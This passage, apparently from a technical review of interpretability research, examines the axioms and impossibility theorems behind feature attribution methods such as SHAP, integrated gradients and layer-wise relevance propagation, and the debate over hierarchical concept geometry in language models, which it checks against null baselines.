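The Shapley value also has a uniqueness theorem, which is correct. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular family of methods that Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, applies the Shapley value to models. It starts from a value function v, which assigns to every set of features the output the model would give if only those features were present. A feature's attribution is the change in v when that feature is added, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added.

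Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity when these axioms are stated for v. Sarpong and Commey outline the argument. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple ones, each equal to 1 if every feature in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. For a simple function, features outside T get 0 by the dummy axiom, and those in T share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Linearity then fixes the attributions for the whole sum. Integrated gradients doesn't contradict this theorem, because it also uses the output at points where features are only partly changed, and v doesn't include those points.

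The theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, and v depends on how they define a feature's absence. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and the input is (1, 1).

- If v replaces absent features with values drawn from the data regardless of the others, then x₂ alone reveals nothing about the output. The attributions are 1 and 0.
- If v is the expected output given the features that are present, then x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, and either feature alone is enough. The attributions are 1/2 and 1/2.

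Both are Shapley values, and each is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own v. The first reflects that the model never uses x₂, the second that x₂ predicts the output just as well. Sarpong and Commey report that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, and that researchers have argued for each of them. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogued four different "Shapley values" for explaining models and recommended that papers state which one they compute, a recommendation Sarpong and Commey endorse.

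### Questions that the attributions cannot answer

Attributions that satisfy every axiom may still tell a user little about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing on some common questions about how a model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear as the paper defines those terms.

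Here, "linear" means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. This differs from the meaning in the 2017 axiom.

A small example conveys the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider two functions of one feature:

r(x) = x

h(x) = 4x up to x = ½, and 3 − 2x after that

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness each gets an attribution of 1. But a small increase in x at the input raises r and lowers h. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which function the model contains. Adding functions of other features doesn't help, because linearity leaves this feature's attribution at 1. A small neural network can compute either function.

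Suppose a user applies some rule to guess, from the attributions alone, whether the output will rise. The attribution is the same number for r and h, so the user guesses "rise" with the same probability p for both. The guess is right with probability p for r and 1 − p for h. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and flipped a coin.

The argument requires a model class rich enough to include functions whose slope changes between the baseline and the input. For a linear model, the attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so one can answer the question from its sign. Bilodeau and colleagues also contrast complete methods with the plain slope at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for r and −2 for h, which gives the right answer for small changes. The 2017 paper's objection to slopes is a good one if the goal is to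 divide up the whole change from the baseline, but not if it is to find out what happens near the input.

The results apply to describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and telling a person what to change to get a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the number of open accounts contributed positively to the score and open another one, which would lower the score if the model behaves like h.

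A theorem that a method *can* fail doesn't show how often it does, and trained networks might rarely look like h. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with another theorem, about how often attributions have the wrong sign on average, and with experiments on eight datasets. They advise defining the task first. Once the task is defined, running the model many times on changed inputs can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. In the loan example, one would raise the number of accounts by one and look at the new score.

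### How defenders of the axioms respond

Sarpong and Commey defend the axiomatic approach by claiming less for it. They hold that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its baseline, path and value function. For the product x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). They consider both valid answers to different questions, and a ten-item checklist would require authors to report which question they asked.

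This deals well with disagreements between methods, but it does not answer the impossibility theorem. The functions r and h have the same baseline, path and attribution, so a user who is told all three still cannot tell which function the model computes. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the results of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it instead as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make it a matter of choosing between axioms, but several methods satisfy both completeness and linearity.

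Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time if the features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others by a linear formula. For a pair of collinear features, the ranking is effectively a coin flip. They checked the argument with 305 theorems in Lean. As a remedy, they propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

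A better defence is to restrict the questions. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a complete and linear method with a fixed baseline gives exactly how much the output would change if a feature were reset to its baseline value. Even this fails for the box, because resetting either number to zero removes the whole volume, a loss of 1, while the attributions are either 2/3 and 1/3 or an equal split. For every model, completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline.

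### How long the errors stood

The symmetry theorem stood for about four years before Lerma and Lucas criticised it, and the misapplied theorem from economics stood for about five. The anonymous reviewers had read carefully enough to find bugs, and Sundararajan and colleagues thank them and two other readers for doing so. But the paper supported its use of the economics theorem with only a citation and a remark, so the reviewers had no proof to check. To find the fault, they would have had to compare the assumptions of a game theory paper with the properties of neural networks.

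Researchers have only partly taken up the corrections. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, but only as a source of "further" theorems. They still present the 2017 axioms as singling out integrated gradients, although the Shapley value and the curved path also satisfy them. They also repeat a smaller mistake from 2017 that Lundstrom and colleagues had corrected, the claim that completeness forces a method to give credit to a feature if it is the only one that changed. A method that credits everything to the top-left pixel satisfies completeness, yet it gives no credit to any other pixel, even if that pixel is the only one that changed.

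One survey is weak evidence about what practitioners do, but they had little reason to change anything because the corrections left the formula for integrated gradients unchanged. Sarpong and Commey say it is still the most widely used path method. The impossibility theorems matter more in practice because they concern what users can conclude from the attributions.

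## Deep Taylor decomposition: does the theory determine the explanation?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that implementation invariance excludes, is justified differently from integrated gradients. Its developers derived its rules from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. The derivation, called deep Taylor decomposition, leaves one choice to the user, who can get almost any attribution by varying it.

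LRP starts with a network's score for a class, say "cat", and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives, called its relevance, among the units below it, until the whole score has reached the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, but this doesn't determine how each unit should divide its share. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) wrote that the choice of rule had been mainly heuristic, and tried to give it a theoretical basis.

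### One neuron, four root points

The theory relies on a root point x̃, an input for which the function f is zero. For a network that detects buildings, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

Since f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum add up to the output if the higher-order terms are negligible, and each term becomes the attribution of one pixel. Searching for a root point of a whole network is slow and can fail, so Montavon and colleagues expand the relevance of one unit at a time, each around its own root point. The resulting terms become the relevances of the layer below, and the process repeats.

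Consider a single neuron that computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). For the input (3, 2) its output is 4. The output reaches zero on the line x₂ = 2x₁, so every point on that line can serve as a root point. With the slopes of the active side, 2 and −1, four of these points give the following attributions:

| Root point | How to find it | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 2.8) | Take the root nearest to the input (the w² rule) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
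| (1, 2) | Shrink only inputs with positive weights (the z⁺ rule) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Take the origin | 6 | −2 |
| (3, 6) | Change only x₂ | 0 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 4. But x₂, which lowers the output, gets positive, negative or zero credit depending on the row, and the last row gives it all the credit.

Montavon and colleagues called a method "consistent" if its attributions add up to the output and are never negative. Consistency rules out the origin but allows the other three points and every other split of 4 into two non-negative parts. They acknowledged that consistency is a weak requirement, since spreading the score evenly over all pixels also meets it. They therefore preferred root points close to the input and within the range of values the inputs can take. They proposed the w² rule for inputs of either sign and the z⁺ rule for layers whose inputs are never negative, where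 the nearest root might be out of range. In the example, the nearest root is in range, so both rules give a permissible answer.

In large image networks, the relevance of a unit also depends on all the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues approximated this relevance as the unit's activation times a constant, which let them use the same rules in every layer. The resulting heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the flame above some matches.

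### Heatmaps that ignored the last layers

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing such heatmaps by replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the heatmap changes. When they randomized the last layer, heatmaps from a related method, guided backpropagation, stayed the same, even though that layer determines the prediction.

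*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to more methods that pass modified scores backwards. Deep Taylor decomposition and the common versions of LRP also failed, and only DeepLIFT passed. For one picture, LRP's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Other researchers had already used the same version of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

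The z⁺ rule explains much of this. Under it, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. After five layers, the first pixel has 43.0% of the relevance if it all started at the first output and 42.8% if it all started at the second, so the heatmap is almost the same whichever output it is supposed to explain.

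Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices maps every starting vector to the same pattern, up to scale, under mild conditions. Real networks have finitely many layers, so they also measured how quickly this happens in two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All the methods they tested except DeepLIFT converged towards a single pattern. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when they removed this mixing, it converged too, as the theory predicted. Integrated gradients and SHAP don't have this problem, because they use the ordinary gradient or only the model's outputs.

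### Fixed and moving root points

The rule's explanations did not depend on the part of the network that makes the decision, even though the rule's derivation seemed solid. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examined the derivation in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022).

They studied networks built from units like the neuron above. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. A first-order expansion is exact inside a region but unreliable in the next, where the slopes are different. The root point must therefore lie in the same region as the input or on its edge. Working layer by layer doesn't relax this requirement. At the top, the relevance function is the output, and each step down adds another layer, which can only shrink the permitted region or leave it unchanged.

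Sixt and Landgraf then distinguished two cases. In the first, the root points are locally constant, meaning that they stay put when the input changes slightly. The relevance of a unit is a slope multiplied by (activation − root point). To pass it down a layer, one has to differentiate this product, which gives two terms. One contains the slope of a slope, which is zero in a linear region. The other contains the derivative of (activation − root point), which is 1 if the root point doesn't move. Only the slope of the relevance above remains. Repeating the step up to the output multiplies the slopes of all the layers, and by the chain rule this product is the network's own gradient. Therefore

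R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the root point is zero and has no relevance, this is the much older method of multiplying each feature's slope by its value. For the neuron above it gives 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2, the attributions from the origin. Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient, but in this case the theory leads back to it.

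In the second case, the root points depend on the input. The z⁺ rule is an example, since its root point for the neuron is (x₂/2, x₂). The derivative of (activation − root point) now includes the derivative of the root point, which the theory does not restrict. Sixt and Landgraf argue that one can justify any explanation by choosing this derivative suitably.

The neuron shows how this works. Pick any function g(x) and use the root point

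(x₁ − g/2, 2x₁ − g)

This root point always lies on the line where the output reaches zero. The attribution to x₁ is 2 × g/2 = g, and x₂ gets the rest, h − g. For example, setting g = 7 gives x₁ an attribution of 7 for every input that activates the neuron.

Sixt and Landgraf prove an exact formula for the extra term, and draw their conclusion about "any explanation" from it by a short informal argument. That conclusion applies to the theory in general. A user who commits to the w² rule gets one definite answer, but needs a reason to choose that rule, which the expansion doesn't supply. Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that it is unclear how chains of these derivatives behave.

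### Where the root points actually lie

The published rules could still be sound if their root points fell in the right region, but there is reason to doubt that they do. Suppose the layer with our neuron has a second neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − 2). This second neuron is active at the input (3, 2) but inactive at both root points, (1.4, 2.8) and (1, 2). In a deep network, the first neuron's relevance can depend on the second through the layers above, so its slopes at the root point may differ from those at the input.

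Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules on a network with three layers, ten inputs and ten units per hidden layer. They left its weights random and drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1. For each root point, they checked whether the network had the same gradient there as at the input. The test was lenient, because two points in the same region always have the same gradient, but points in different regions can also share one by coincidence.

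None of the four rules reached the required 100%. Under the γ rule, a later variant that favours positive weights less strictly than z⁺, only 38.7% of the root points passed. At 13.85% of the root points, the network's output was exactly the same as at the original input. A root point is supposed to remove whatever the network detected, so these points cannot explain the output.

One small, untrained network is enough to refute the claim that the rules always satisfy the theorem's requirement, but it doesn't show how often they fail to in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect more failures in deeper networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

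### How defenders responded

Arras and colleagues had tested the z⁺ rule on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects. The benchmark records which objects each question is about, and the rule's heatmaps highlighted those objects well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap changed considerably when they asked a different question, but looked the same when they had the method explain a wrong answer to the same question, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". This network attaches the question to the image features before its final layers, so the heatmap can reflect the question without showing how the network arrives at its answer. A method with this fault could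 therefore still score well on the benchmark.

Another response, from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, was to combine rules. They used z⁺ for the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, and a rule close to gradient times input for the later, fully connected layers. The heatmaps then did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this as an improvement, but object that the later layers can only brighten or dim regions of a fixed pattern, on a coarse grid of, for example, 8 by 8 cells. They also report that LRP's developers later advised users to inspect each network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This may be good practical advice, but it makes the explanation depend partly on users' preferences.

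*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the heatmaps differently, as representing the input information that a network uses in its decision, not as scores for the pixels. It also points out that such methods have detected spurious correlations, where a model relies on a coincidence in its training data. If this interpretation is right, the heatmaps have a use, but they don't divide up the prediction as they should under the 2015 theory.

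### The same theory in transformers

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, still uses deep Taylor decomposition to explain transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers combine information from different words by multiplying attention weights by lists of numbers called values, and AttnLRP uses the theory to divide relevance between these two factors. Each factor's first-order term equals the whole product, so the two terms add up to twice the output, and AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance.

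You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved at the BlackboxNLP workshop that this rule violates implementation invariance. Their counterexample is x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which give 24:

- A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. The attributions are (6, 6, 12).
- A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12 to x₁ and divides the other 12 between x₂ and x₃. The attributions are (12, 6, 6).

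You and colleagues also trained a small attention network on handwritten digits and computed its products in both orders with the same weights. The two sets of AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79, although the networks computed the same function. A standard transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. For real transformers, the proof is a reason for caution about the rule, but it doesn't show that two ways of running the same model give different heatmaps.

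The rule's usefulness is a separate question. You et al. compared several methods on BERT with two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. They measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed. They also used a deletion score, which is higher when removing low-ranked words affects the prediction little and removing high-ranked words affects it a lot. CP-LRP is an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values.

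| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

AttnLRP beats integrated gradients on both measures, even though integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance. CP-LRP, which skips the Taylor-based rules for attention, agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST and about equally well on IMDB. You et al. attribute much of the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which is another first-order expansion. When attention is spread evenly, the local slopes are poor predictors of the effect of removing a word entirely.

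Masking words, like altering pixels, can produce unrealistic inputs. These results also cover only one language model, two sets of reviews, and the class that the model predicted. The CLEVR-XAI heatmaps looked right for the predicted class too, so anyone who wants to know why a model chose one answer over another should also compute the heatmap for the other answer and check that it differs.

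## Concept geometry in language models: does the result need a trained model?

A language model holds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers look for concepts in the arrangement of these vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a concept and its subconcepts, such as animal and mammal, must form right angles in a particular sense. They found these right angles in two open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. The paper won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability and was presented at ICLR 2025 in a talk reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions.

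Critics soon produced similar plots from nonsense categories and from untrained vectors. The dispute is therefore about which parts of the result exceed a null baseline, in which the vectors have no connection to meaning.

### Concepts as vectors

By its last step, a language model has turned the text so far into a vector λ. Each token y has its own vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The dot product λ·γ(y) is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens, and each vector has 2,048 entries.

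Park and colleagues treat a concept such as "animal" as a set of tokens and look for a vector ℓ that steers the model towards the concept. Adding ℓ to λ must make animal words more likely. It must not affect the choice between kinds of animal, such as mammal and bird, or concepts that can vary independently of "animal", such as the language of the text.

Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with ℓ. If "cat" had a larger dot product than "dog", adding ℓ would make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with ℓ. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ so that its dot product with each animal word equals the squared length of ℓ.

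In two dimensions, suppose "dog" is at (1, 1), "eagle" at (1, −1) and "car" at (0, 0). The vectors ℓ_animal = (1, 0) and ℓ_mammal = (1, 1) meet all these requirements. Their difference is (0, 1), which is at right angles to ℓ_animal. The paper's central theorem is that this always happens when such vectors exist:

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0

The proof treats the difference as the direction that contrasts mammals with other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change that contrast, so the two are perpendicular. (One step of the printed proof has lengths where squared lengths belong, which does no harm.)

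The theorem does not assume that the model is trained or that the tokens in a set have anything in common. It would apply equally to the set "dog", "sandwich" and "running" if a suitable vector existed for it. A trained model can differ from an untrained one in whether such vectors exist for meaningful sets. An exact vector is unlikely to exist, because its 2,048 entries would have to satisfy about 256,000 equations, one for each token. Park and colleagues expect only approximate vectors in practice.

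### Whitening

The theorem also needs a definition of a right angle, which the model's predictions don't determine. If we double one entry of every token vector and halve the same entry of λ, every dot product λ·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between token vectors change.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the scaling themselves. They want a "causal inner product", which is a way of measuring angles that puts independently variable concepts at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

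g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening shifts a set of vectors so that their average is zero and rescales them so that they have the same spread in every direction. For example, four tokens at (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) already have an average of zero, but their standard deviation is 2.12 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.71 in the direction (1, −1). Whitening divides each vector's component in each of these directions by the standard deviation in that direction, which sends (2, 1) to (1.41, 0) and (1, 2) to (0, 1.41). The angle between these two vectors increases from 37 to 90 degrees.

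Whitening created this right angle, and it would have done the same for any two opposite pairs that don't all lie on one line. It can't make every pair perpendicular when there are far more tokens than dimensions, but the example shows why right angles measured after whitening need a null baseline. Park and colleagues report that the theorem's right angles in Gemma disappear when the vectors are centred but not whitened. They see this as support for the causal inner product, but a sceptic could say that whitening produces the pattern.

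### Right angles from nonsense

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a 2024 LessWrong post, critics ran the original code on two new sets of categories that ChatGPT had written. One set covered emotions, and the other had five nonsense categories with words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots looked much like those for animals. Joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, although the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

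Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extended the critique in an ICLR blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They got the same kinds of plots from random, untrained token vectors.

The general argument is that random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, which corresponds to little more than one degree away from a right angle.

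A related argument succeeds against another of the paper's claims. In the abstract of their first version, Park and colleagues claimed that simple categories form simplices, a family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. But any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron. The published version calls the shapes polytopes and puts the simplex result in an appendix. A reader of the LessWrong post who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

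However, the tendency of random vectors to be nearly perpendicular does not explain the theorem's right angle, which is between a parent vector p and the difference c − p, where c is a child vector. If p and c have length 1 and are perpendicular, then p·(c − p) = 0 − 1 = −1. Dividing by the lengths of p and c − p, which are 1 and √2, gives a cosine of −0.71, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0. Something else must have produced the right angles in the nonsense plots.

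### Checking the critics' example

The critics had an example that identifies the cause, although it contains two mistakes. Its vocabulary has only six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The first three tokens are "bleggs", and token a is also a "lant". These are made-up categories, and "lant" is a child of "blegg". The critics represent "blegg" by a + b + c and "lant" by a, and state that the theorem's dot product is zero. In fact it is

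(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

The sum has the wrong length. Its dot product with a is 1, but its squared length is 3, and the paper requires the two to be equal. The average, (a + b + c)/3, meets the requirement, because both numbers are 1/3. It gives

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The other mistake is assuming that whitening makes the six vectors exactly perpendicular. Whitening also centres them, so they add up to zero. If they were perpendicular, the dot product of a with the sum of all six would be 1, but it must be 0. The closest they can get to perpendicular is to spread out evenly, with a cosine of −1/5 between any two. In that case the dot product of a with the blegg average is (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2, and the squared length of the average is also 0.2, so the difference is again zero.

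The conclusion therefore still holds after both corrections. In a small enough vocabulary, made-up categories satisfy the theorem's relation exactly. Critiques need checking as much as the papers they criticise, but an error in a critique doesn't show that the paper is right.

Park and colleagues prove a more general version of the example in an appendix. Suppose the token vectors are random, and therefore nearly perpendicular, with squared length d. A parent concept has N words, some of which also belong to a child concept, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the parent and child vectors is d/N, regardless of how many words the child has. The squared length of the parent vector is also d/N, so the parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors. This happens because every word in the child concept is also in the parent.

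### The authors' reply

Park pointed out in the comments on the LessWrong post that the critics' plot of joy and sadness used the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, but not the vector for joy. When Park estimated the joy vector from the critics' own word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The two vectors are therefore neither at right angles nor opposite. The critics later reported that the authors saw no reason to expect opposites, since some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics were still worried about what this means for steering a model.

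Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the published version adds several. Its experiments use 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept has at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. To estimate a concept's vector, Park and colleagues look for a direction along which the concept's words have nearly equal values, far from the values of other words.

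The main baseline shuffles the trained vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "diamond". This keeps the same set of vectors but removes their connection to the tokens' meanings. "Parent–child cosine" in the table is the cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, which the theorem predicts is zero.

| Measurement on Gemma-2B nouns | Trained vectors | Shuffled vectors |
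|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words on their concept's vector (theory: 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | positive | near 0 |
| Parent–child cosine, using all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| Parent–child cosine, using separate samples of 70% of the words | near 0 | about −0.2 |

When the estimates use all words, the parent–child cosine is near zero even for shuffled vectors, so a near-zero cosine is not evidence that the model encodes a hierarchy. The last row removes much of the effect of shared words by drawing a separate random sample of words for every concept. The dot product of the two averages is still d/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because its average now uses fewer words. For random vectors, this gives a cosine of −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times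 as many, which is consistent with the shuffled result of about −0.2.

The trained vectors stay near zero because animal words share a common component, so different samples of them have similar averages. The held-out words in the first row show this more directly, and there the trained model clearly beats its baseline. A vector that Park and colleagues fitted to 70% of a concept's words also picks out the other 30%, which it could not do after shuffling.

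Another baseline pairs each child with a randomly chosen parent. The cosines are then far from zero, as expected if most unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. This rules out the simplest form of the critique, that any two concepts would pass the test because the space has so many dimensions.

When words share a component, a parent–child cosine near zero is less surprising than it looks. Suppose each concept's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, and each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child. The parent's vector is then the average of the children's vectors, weighted by their word counts. With the same weights, the children's deviations from the parent cancel out, so the average of ℓ_parent·(ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) over the children is zero whatever the vectors are. Only the spread around zero can be informative. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate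 than the plain average, so the cancellation may not be exact for their vectors.

### A steering test without a baseline

The theorem starts from a requirement about steering, which Park and colleagues also tested. They added a vector of length 1 pointing from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, so many individual pairs shifted noticeably, even though the definition allows no change for any pair.

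This test has no shuffled baseline, and it uses the same words that determined the vectors. Random vectors could produce a similar result. After whitening, token vectors have an average squared length of 2,048. For two random sets of 200 such vectors, a step of length 1 from one average towards the other would raise the log-odds of the second set by

√(2,048/200 + 2,048/200) ≈ 4.5

and would leave the average log-odds between subsets of either set unchanged. The paper's largest effect, 14.4 for a vector from "scientist" to "contestant", is harder to explain in this way. Even for two sets of 50 words, the smallest size allowed, the same formula gives only about 9.

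### The same geometry from word counts

The shuffled baselines show that the result needs vectors that reflect meaning, but such vectors don't have to come from a language model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other in text. Their measure of co-occurrence is roughly the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. On average it falls with the distance d between the words in WordNet's hierarchy, approximately as

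f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

A word and its parent are one step apart and score about 0.57, two siblings score 0.17, and two words four steps apart score 0.01.

Word2vec, an older method, learns word vectors from neighbouring words. The dot products of these vectors approximate this measure. Nava and Wyart proved that, in a symmetric tree, the main directions of variation then separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma-2B across many small trees from WordNet, and the agreement was much better than when they shuffled the words.

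They also repeated the parent–child test with separate 70% samples, comparing Gemma with artificial vectors built without a language model, from the formula for f(d) alone. These vectors contain no information except distances in the hierarchy. The parent–child cosines were again close to, but not exactly, zero, and those for shuffled parents were clearly displaced from zero.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. Park and colleagues derived the right angle from the requirement that steering towards "animal" must not favour mammals over birds. Word counts give almost the same angle without that requirement, so observing the angle doesn't show that the model meets it. The new theory describes word2vec and leaves out ambiguous words, and nobody has extended it to the way transformers learn.

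### Controls for other geometric claims

Park and colleagues studied only the final layer and single-token concepts. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the intermediate layers. They learned linear maps from the activation of a child concept, such as "Tokyo", to that of its parent, "Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Across four models, this method identified the right parent in 74–84% of cases. When they shuffled the parent labels, it did so in 0.7–1.8% of cases.

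They also used the resulting directions to change what the model predicted as the parent. In Llama 3.1 8B this succeeded 56% of the time, against 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Random directions are an easy baseline because they are nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses. Directions from a standard linear classifier, a harder baseline, succeeded 35% of the time. The results also varied a lot between models. For organisms, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B but changed the prediction only 12% of the time. The study provides evidence that models use hierarchical information, but it doesn't test for right angles.

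For older word vectors, Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, combined two kinds of baseline. One consists of random vectors with the same average and covariance as the real ones. The other comes from retraining the vectors on text whose words are in random order, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. The two can lead to different conclusions:

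- **Dimension.** Around a typical word, the vectors from word2vec and GloVe, a similar method, vary in about 26 or 27 dimensions, against 61 to 71 for the random vectors. Retraining on shuffled text left at most 13% of a similar gap, so most of it depends on which words occur together.
- **Curvature.** All the models trained on normal text also had higher curvature, a measure of how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap, than the random vectors. But for skip-gram, a version of word2vec, retraining on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. Beating the random vectors was therefore no proof that the structure came from word contexts.

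A measure that other researchers had used as a sign of tree-like structure was within two standard deviations of its average for the random vectors. The retraining results come from one portion of Wikipedia and three shuffled copies of it.

The same approach could test the steering requirement behind Park and colleagues' theorem. Researchers would fit a parent concept's vector to some of its words, then measure how much adding the vector changes the odds between pairs of held-out words from different child concepts, such as a mammal and a bird. They would do this for a language model, for word2vec trained on the same text, and for both after retraining on shuffled text. If adding the vector changed those odds at least as much in the language model as in word2vec, for the same gain in the parent concept, the right angles would reflect word statistics that much simpler methods also capture.

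## Causal abstraction: which matches between a network and an algorithm count

Steering and patching experiments change a network's activations and record what happens to the output. Causal abstraction defines implementation in terms of such changes, so a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend this definition as an account of what it means for any system, such as a brain or a neural network, to carry out a computation.

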